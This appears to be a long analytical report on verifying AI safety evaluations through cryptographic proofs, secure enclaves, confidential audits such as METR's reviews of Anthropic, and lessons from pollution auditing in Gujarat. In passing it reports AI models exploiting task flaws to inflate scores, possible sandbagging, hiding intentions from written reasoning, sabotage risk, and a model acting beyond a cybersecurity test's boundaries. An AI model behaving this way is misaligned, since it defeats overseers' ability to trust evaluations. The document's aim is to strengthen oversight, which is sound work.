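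A verifier of any such proof relies mainly on mathematics, but must also trust some people and software. Some proof systems start with a setup in which participants create secret numbers and then destroy them, and anyone who kept all of these numbers could forge proofs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) could use a setup with more than 75 participants, which is safe if at least one of them was honest. The software can also contain mistakes. FlashProve's designers proved their protocol's security in Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out.

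### Secure hardware

Instead of a mathematical proof, the parties can use a computer that neither can interfere with. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer also builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the list of hashes, producing an attestation. An outsider can build the same software from its public source code, compare the hashes, and send secret data to the enclave only if they match.

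Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a protocol for testing models. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and test program. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can tamper with the rest, and releases a single result. It also publishes a new attestation in a log, tying that result to the hashes of the model and the test. Customers later use the model through a second enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. This enclave signs each answer together with the prompt and the audit result.

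Their prototype ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The enclave could not use a GPU, so they had to compress the model, and its accuracy on a knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes most of that overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on model size. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines that also encrypt the links between GPUs, so a larger model can now be spread over several.

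In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test of one organisation's proprietary, frontier-class model on another's secret questions that kept both the model and the questions secret. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and belonged to a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Staff of AVERI, a non-profit research institute that studies AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers. The test was a large step up from a 2024 pilot by some of the same researchers, which used GPT-2 and five rows of data, but the model still ran on a single GPU. The paper shows that the method works, but it gives no scores and so doesn't show how safe the model is.

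Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also fell short of the design. Under their scheme, a developer can hide parts of its code from the assessor if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Google's code relied on proprietary operations that would have taken too long to replace, so the enclave could not confirm this for all of it, and AVERI accepted that. Outsiders could not reproduce every software build exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

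An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire. Here Google supplied the model, the cloud and the verification service, so the assessor had to trust the company with the most to gain from a good score. The same test would have been much more convincing on another company's cloud.

The survey notes that the chips' enclaves are vulnerable to physical attack, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them. They suggest running the same test on chips from different makers, so that outsiders can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to forge but puts the secrets at greater risk, since an attacker needs to break only one chip to leak them.

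| Method | What outsiders must trust | Reported cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the test | Whoever holds the weights and repeats the run | About one more run | Any model that the assessor can run |
| Full proof | The cryptography and its software | About 40 to 90 times the ordinary computation | 400.7 billion parameters |
| Sampled proof | The same, and a random choice that the developer cannot predict | 21 minutes for 5 chunks out of 163 | 70 billion parameters |
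| Secure hardware | The chip maker, the cloud company and the code in the enclave | Under 7% extra on recent GPUs | 70 billion parameters in speed tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an assessment |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where people trust only cryptography and want evidence they can recheck later. It recommends sampling for a fast, continuous stream of answers, and enclaves where people are willing to trust the hardware. A developer could combine them, with a full proof of the safety test and an attestation for each answer in the product, but both would have to refer to the same weights in the same numerical form. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is separate from the proposal by Schnabl and colleagues, shows how to make this connection in hardware. An open-source server hashes the weights it loads and includes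 the hash in its attestation, and customers look up the score that an earlier audit attached to that hash.

### Proofs about training

A commitment to the weights doesn't show how the developer produced them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that developers keep a record of intermediate versions of a model, so that a verifier could repeat selected parts of the training. Rounding interferes with this, as it does with repeated tests. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed that an auditor with a different type of GPU could reproduce a training run exactly if the developer recorded how it rounded borderline numbers. They tried this on models up to the size of GPT-2.

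Waiwitlikhit and colleagues replaced the repetition with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to every training example, takes the examples in an order fixed by public randomness, and proves that each update of the weights was computed correctly. Afterwards anyone can propose a question about the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof. A copyright holder could ask whether a certain book was in the training data, and an assessor could ask whether any of the 3,000 requests were. If the proven answer to the assessor was no, it would be direct evidence that the test data was independent of development, although a search for exact copies would miss close rewordings.

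Reported audit costs started at $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and a large language model needs far more computation. The method also reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect tampering that occurred before the developer committed to the data.

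The newest work handles larger models by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and proves the score that the committed weights achieve on the auditor's text. It does not retrace the training, although its name refers to proof of training. The survey still describes training as substantially harder to prove than the use of a finished model, and proving the whole training of a frontier model is not yet feasible.

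### The 3,000 requests under the protocol

With full proofs or a sound enclave, an outsider doesn't have to trust the developer to report the answers honestly. The log shows whether there were other runs, and the seed prevents repeated attempts at the same request. If the assessor wrote the requests after the developer committed to the weights, the developer cannot have trained that model on them. The protocol also links the tested model to the product, which neither an outside assessor nor a hidden test set can do alone.

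That connection is firmer when somebody checks more of the product's answers. Suppose customers challenge 299 answers at random and every proof is valid. By the same arithmetic as for clean tests, they can be 95% confident that other models produced no more than 1% of the answers. If the committed model helps with 0.1% of dangerous requests, but an unknown model handles 1% of them and helps every time, the product's overall rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times what the developer claimed. Limiting substitutions to 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 challenges, all with valid proofs. An enclave that signs every answer avoids this problem if customers check the signatures.

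A proof can establish that a grading program gave 3,000 passes, but not that the program recognises harm. In the Google trial, outsiders would have to rely on the judgement of AVERI's staff. The requests may also differ from what real attackers send. Secrecy makes this harder to notice, because outsiders cannot see whether the assessor wrote 3,000 different requests or reworded 300.

### Objections and replies

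South and colleagues concede that a verified evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. A cryptographic proof could lend authority to a weak test. They suggest that an assessor could publish separate proofs of facts about a hidden test set. More simply, commitments would let the assessor publish the requests once they are no longer in use. Anyone could then judge their quality and confirm that they were the ones used in the test. The judgement would come late, perhaps after the developer had replaced the model, but an assessor who expects it has a reason to write good requests.

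The protocol catches honest mistakes as well as fraud, so it is useful even if a well-known developer is unlikely to risk its reputation by faking a score. Schnabl and colleagues mention mixed-up audit results and the accidental release of the wrong version, and a company might never notice either. Computing cost may no longer be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become the bottleneck, and both should get cheaper with standard contracts and software.

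The hardest objection is that a developer could use a model it has not committed to. As Lim and Yong put it, a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing, serve it to the public with valid proofs, and use a more dangerous one inside the company. Every proof would be correct, because each covers only one computation, not everything the developer's computers were doing.

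Brundage and colleagues, whose highest proposed grades of audit would need tools like these, suggest accounting for computing power instead. If a developer could show what its chips had been used for, outsiders could rule out an undisclosed model above a certain size. The approach is promising because training a frontier model takes far more chips than a company can easily hide. But it requires a trustworthy count of the chips and reliable evidence about long training runs. It would also miss a small model, and it might miss a dangerous version of the approved model, since brief retraining can take too little computing power to detect this way.

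## Developer-led assessment and outside audit with confidential access

Company records and employees' knowledge can show whether managers ignored a warning from staff, or whether training taught a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. A technical proof of a test result cannot show either, and a developer may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. Outsiders must then trust the developer's account or rely on someone who has examined the evidence confidentially. Developers increasingly invite outside reviewers to do this, but mostly see them as contributors to an assessment that the company leads. Advocates of auditing want these reviewers to examine the company itself.

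### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, treats assessment as mainly the job of developers' own teams. These teams first test whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. If it could, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them, so outside assessments can add to the internal work but not replace it. Commenters to NTIA in the United States likewise saw internal assessments as something independent assessments could draw on.

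The Forum gives outside assessment three purposes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. For confirmation, an assessor examines the developer's own work, for example by rerunning some of the tests, asking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or tracing the argument from the test results to the release decision. For robustness, the assessor chooses different methods, such as writing new test questions or attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. For supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

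Some of these services are more useful than others to someone outside the company. Re-running a developer's tests can expose a false report or a faulty grader, but only new requests provide independence of data. A specialist who designs a test for the developer's team has helped produce the evidence, so someone else would need to assess it. The Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims.

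The Forum also acknowledges the limits of confirmation. Replication needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to obtain. A reviewer who only reads the test design will miss mistakes that appear when the test runs. A reviewer of the whole argument works from documents that describe the system the developer intended, which may not match the one in operation.

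Developers' other main concern is secrecy. Exact replication could expose techniques that competitors would like to copy, and a detailed account of a safeguard could help attackers get around it. Testing can also be hazardous. Testers sometimes work with lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability, so a mistake in their set-up can do more harm than an ordinary customer's mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that at two outside testing partners, a model's activity had extended beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. The partners identified these incidents themselves, however, and OpenAI took them as a reason for closer collaboration.

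*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models, and classes 68% as internal. The balance may be shifting toward outside evaluation. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

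### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it invites outside testers because they can validate safety claims and protect the company against its own blind spots. Six months later, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), it set out what it thinks a good outside test requires.

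Evaluators should first state which kind of claim they are testing, such as whether a model can do something at all, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. The claim determines the right "harness", which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model works on a task. A comparison needs the same conditions for every model. A test of what a model can do needs the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably choose, since a model that fails in a crude harness may succeed in a better one.

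One argument for developer-led assessment is that developers know their systems best. An outsider who uses a model badly will understate how capable, and so how dangerous, it is. In one set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends presenting such a result as a lower bound. It also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to include a run through Codex, its coding agent.

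Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to look for such exploits in every assessment, along with refusals, broken tasks, test answers in the training data and deliberate underperformance.

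An auditor could accept nearly all of this advice, but it concerns tests of a model. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate whether a model is inclined to misbehave, as opposed to whether it can. OpenAI also makes the disclosures it recommends subject to security and confidentiality concerns, without specifying who decides when they apply.

### The case for auditing the company

Brundage and colleagues object that companies are "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. They think publishing more would not be enough, because many facts that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They accept the developers' argument about secrets but conclude from it that someone independent must see the evidence on the public's behalf, since the public cannot. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential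 buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. They would examine the models the company uses internally as well as those it sells, along with its defences against theft and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about the whole after examining only one part. For example, a model could refuse all 3,000 dangerous requests while the company guarded its weights so badly that a thief could copy them and remove the refusals.

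They also want each audit finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to expire when one of them no longer holds. Slow-moving matters such as management would get periodic deep reviews, a major change such as a new model would trigger its own review, and software would monitor things that change daily.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Forum represents companies that would have to undergo audits, and the contributors to the auditing proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry them out.

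### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" could mean anything from a week of testing to years of inspection, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on its claims.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
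|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information that the company provides | The peak of existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
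| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor on an important point | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out a hidden model, for example, an auditor needs evidence that the company did not select, such as a reliable account of its computing power, and no one could yet produce such an account for a frontier developer. The confidential test of a Google model in November 2026 has since supplied one small part of the technology needed. Auditing organisations would also have to grow quickly without lowering their standards.

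The levels describe how hard it would be to fool the auditor, not how safe the company is. An auditor could complete an AAL-2 audit and report that the company is dangerous, and a company that has never been audited may still be safe.

### Degrees of access

What an assessor can find out depends on the access the developer gives. Suppose the assessor again wants to check the claim that a model helps with at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests.

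| Access | What the assessor can do with it | What the assessor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product ("black-box" access) | Send new dangerous requests and grade the answers | That the product will stay the same, and that other users get the same model |
| Versions with lowered safeguards, and advice on using them | Measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards | That the developer shared the best methods it knows |
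| The model's written reasoning | See whether it refused because it recognised a test | That the text is unedited and training did not make it misleading |
| Weights and training data | Examine the model's internal workings, and search the data for the test requests | That these are the weights in use and the data is complete |
| Internal records | Count the test runs and read about incidents | That nobody left anything out |
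| Interviews with staff | Ask about what was never written down, and compare accounts | That the people interviewed know the answer and give it |

A developer can grant these kinds of access in any order. An assessor may read internal records without having access to the weights, or test a model for months without speaking to anyone who trained it. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning when they needed it to look for deception or awareness of being tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies protect their most sensitive material by showing it on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or by having an AI system summarise it. An auditor who reads only the summary has to trust the system that wrote it.

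### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how such access works. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, including passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR also received a draft review by an internal team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's capability thresholds.

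METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR would otherwise have had to assume. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, and that nobody had directly trained the model's written reasoning to look acceptable.

The last of these produced the most useful result. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which makes its written reasoning weaker evidence of what it intends. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake. An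 internal reviewer could have asked the same question, but METR's request led to the correction.

METR had to take other facts on trust. The argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor rested partly on estimates of "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic openly called for volunteers, and METR could contact them and others privately. By the time of publication, METR had held only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

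One interview is a weak check. If a tenth of the relevant staff knew something that contradicted the checklist and were willing to say so, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would miss it 90% of the time. Fifteen interviews would miss it about 21% of the time, and 29 would miss it less than 5% of the time. Volunteers are not a random sample, and may be more or less willing than their colleagues to criticise the company.

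METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without reasoning about them in writing, in which case Anthropic's tests would miss them, though METR thought this unlikely. The exchange also improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

The public saw most of Anthropic's report, and METR vouched for the rest, finding the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. But it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of whether the company confirmed each assumption.

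### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

In March 2026 METR published a second review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* draws on answers to more than two dozen private questions, and some of those answers revealed problems that the public report had left out. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power, but told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic manual check found nothing worse in that 4% than in the rest, which greatly reduced METR's uncertainty.

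Anthropic also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed was flawed, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but it also considered undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments slightly more likely.

One of METR's recommendations was that Anthropic set aside some of its techniques for assessing a model's behaviour and never use them to guide improvements to the model. Like a held-out test set, these techniques would show whether the model behaves well in general or has only learned to do well on the tests used to improve it.

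METR's most critical review followed in May. It covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could, although 3 had initially thought it likely and 2 had thought it was already possible. The company contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the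 model on reflection.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box, although a catastrophe with a 45% chance is nothing like a very low risk.
- The opening told employees that the survey was a main input to a decision about a safety threshold. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
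- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of these conversations.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no".

Sixteen people are also too few to rule much out. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no immediately, the calculation used for test runs with no failures would allow as many as 17% of their colleagues to disagree. The question also left a gap in the argument because, as METR points out, AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

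Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible claim that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence. The case resembles Sion and April's programs, which worked correctly although their builder's tests could not have shown it. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model before any evidence from public use exists.

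### More access and heavier redaction

METR's access grew during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents they used internally. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR could not make such a statement about its next large project. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast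 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge it for themselves. This matters more than usual because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts could have usefully disagreed about it.

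As part of the same project, METR reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

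Auditing advocates can cite this case, in which someone with confidential access told the public something that the company's own report had obscured. It also illustrates a worry about relying on such people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can apply agreed rules to a company's books in private. Cotra worries that without such rules, a private verdict is only an opaque judgement, and that the field cannot develop standards unless more people can see the evidence.

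Brundage and colleagues could reply that some facts will stay secret whatever anyone recommends, and that an expert's judgement of them is better than none. Both points seem right, but the case for secrecy is stronger for details of how to train a model faster than for the survey's wording, which gives competitors little help. Publishing the wording would have let anyone find the faults that METR found.

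### Assurance outside the frontier companies

Most organisations that use AI can't call on an outside evaluator like METR. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a prototype assurance process for more ordinary systems. It starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, and interview questions for each of those people. The assessor then grades the system against good practice and writes a report in a format adapted from accounting.

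The researchers tried the process on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and a system that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed experts about the process. They found early evidence that it was usable in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. Two cases are too few to show how often it would miss a serious fault. But the prototype addresses a weakness of METR's first review, because it includes interviews with everyone responsible from the start and doesn't depend on who volunteers.

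### What companies do with the findings

An outside finding makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looks for public evidence that companies do. It draws on 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. It classes 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

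No specific and proportionate response was found for 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers responded to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action on only one.

The study cannot show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. A developer may fix a fault without announcing it, especially if an announcement would help attackers, or may credit the fix to its own team. Anthropic's revisions in response to METR show that companies do sometimes react, although rewriting a risk report is not the same as changing a model. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also contributed to the proposal for frontier AI auditing, so the result supports a position he already held. Still, the definition is reasonable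 for assurance evidence, because a fix that nobody outside the company can detect gives customers no grounds for more confidence, even if it reassures the company's own staff.

The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying remedies and following up. NASA's reviewers already follow each problem until it is closed, but an AI evaluator cannot do this if its access ends when its report comes out.

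## Does it matter who chooses, pays and can silence the assessor?

An AI company usually chooses its outside evaluators and decides what to show them and which details they may publish. Many people who sell assurance think this can work if evaluators follow strict professional rules. Others think a client with this much power will influence the verdict whatever the rules, so somebody else should choose the assessor, pay the fee and control publication. Nobody has tested these views on AI audits, and the best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in western India.

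### The case for professional rules

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants AI assessors to follow rules like those that already apply to accountants and security auditors. They would disclose commercial ties to a client before starting, judge against defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Accreditation could add an outside check on their competence. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in this proposal.

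Desai says such rules should expose, for example, a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to examine only a few of them, and then reports favourably. A customer who sees only the verdict may take it as an endorsement of the whole system. The rules would reveal both the earlier work and the narrow scope, but the developer could still choose and pay the firm.

Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but in the United States a private non-profit corporation has overseen the auditors of public companies since 2002. It decides who may audit these companies, and it can investigate auditors and fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to also make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) recount this history in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the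 Response of Polluting Firms* and add that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This suggests that payment influenced the ratings, but the agencies may also have differed in other ways, which an experiment can rule out.

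### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when its High Court concluded that government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the air, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

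The court foresaw the conflict of interest, and the professional rules are fairly strict on paper. Each team of four needs suitable degrees and must renew its certification every two years. A firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

Auditors and factories both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but properly auditing a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

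Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories and changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
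- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

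Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the limit in 29% of cases. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious to anyone who expected a dirty factory. Under the new system, that rate fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firms reported more truthfully on factories that had been unable to choose them, so better auditors did not account for the difference. Higher profits did not explain it either. The researchers estimated that doing the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the fee rose by only about 21,000 on average.

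Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat readings would have left auditors free to take side payments. Repeat readings alone would have been a weak deterrent while factories could still choose auditors known for leniency. Randomly assigning auditors to factories would have achieved little if the fee had been too small to pay for the measurements.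 They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, though it doesn't come from the experiment's randomized comparison.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Gujarat hardly enforced its professional rules for auditors, so the experiment doesn't show that well-enforced rules would fail. It shows that qualifications, a limit on repeat business and a threat of expulsion were not enough when nobody checked the auditors' work. But that check has to be done by someone the audited company did not choose, so anyone who defends the rules on this ground concedes that the company can't safely control the whole process.

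Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. One large difference is that a second team can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, while AI assessors have few measurements that can be checked this way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and how little agreement there is on the main risks. A second assessor could re-run 3,000 dangerous requests or regrade the answers, but if two assessors disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, no third measurement can show which of them is right.

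Repeat checks also deter more when they are spread over many findings. If the colleges chose each reading independently at a rate of 20%, an auditor in Gujarat who invented ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. An AI assessor who writes one large report a year would face only a 20% chance of being checked that year if an overseer picked one report in five. The overseer would deter more by rechecking a random fifth of the factual findings in every report.

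Random assignment requires enough qualified assessors. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Frontier AI has far fewer suitable assessors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role without one. If only two teams can judge a model's ability to help with biological weapons, choosing between them at random adds little independence, and adding weaker teams would increase independence but reduce competence.

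Outside evaluators of AI also seem much more honest to begin with than Gujarat's auditors were. Nobody has shown that they invent results, and METR has several times published conclusions that its host disputed or had not reached. The new rules would therefore probably prevent fewer false reports than they did in Gujarat. They might still reduce subtler bias, such as softening the wording or dropping a line of inquiry that annoys the client.

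The fall in pollution may be the finding that applies least to AI. Factories responded to accurate reports because a regulator read them and could close a plant. Few AI evaluators report to anyone with comparable power, so more truthful reports might change AI companies' behaviour much less.

### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, which nobody proposed for Gujarat's auditors. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and wants outsiders to be able to confirm that they are doing so.

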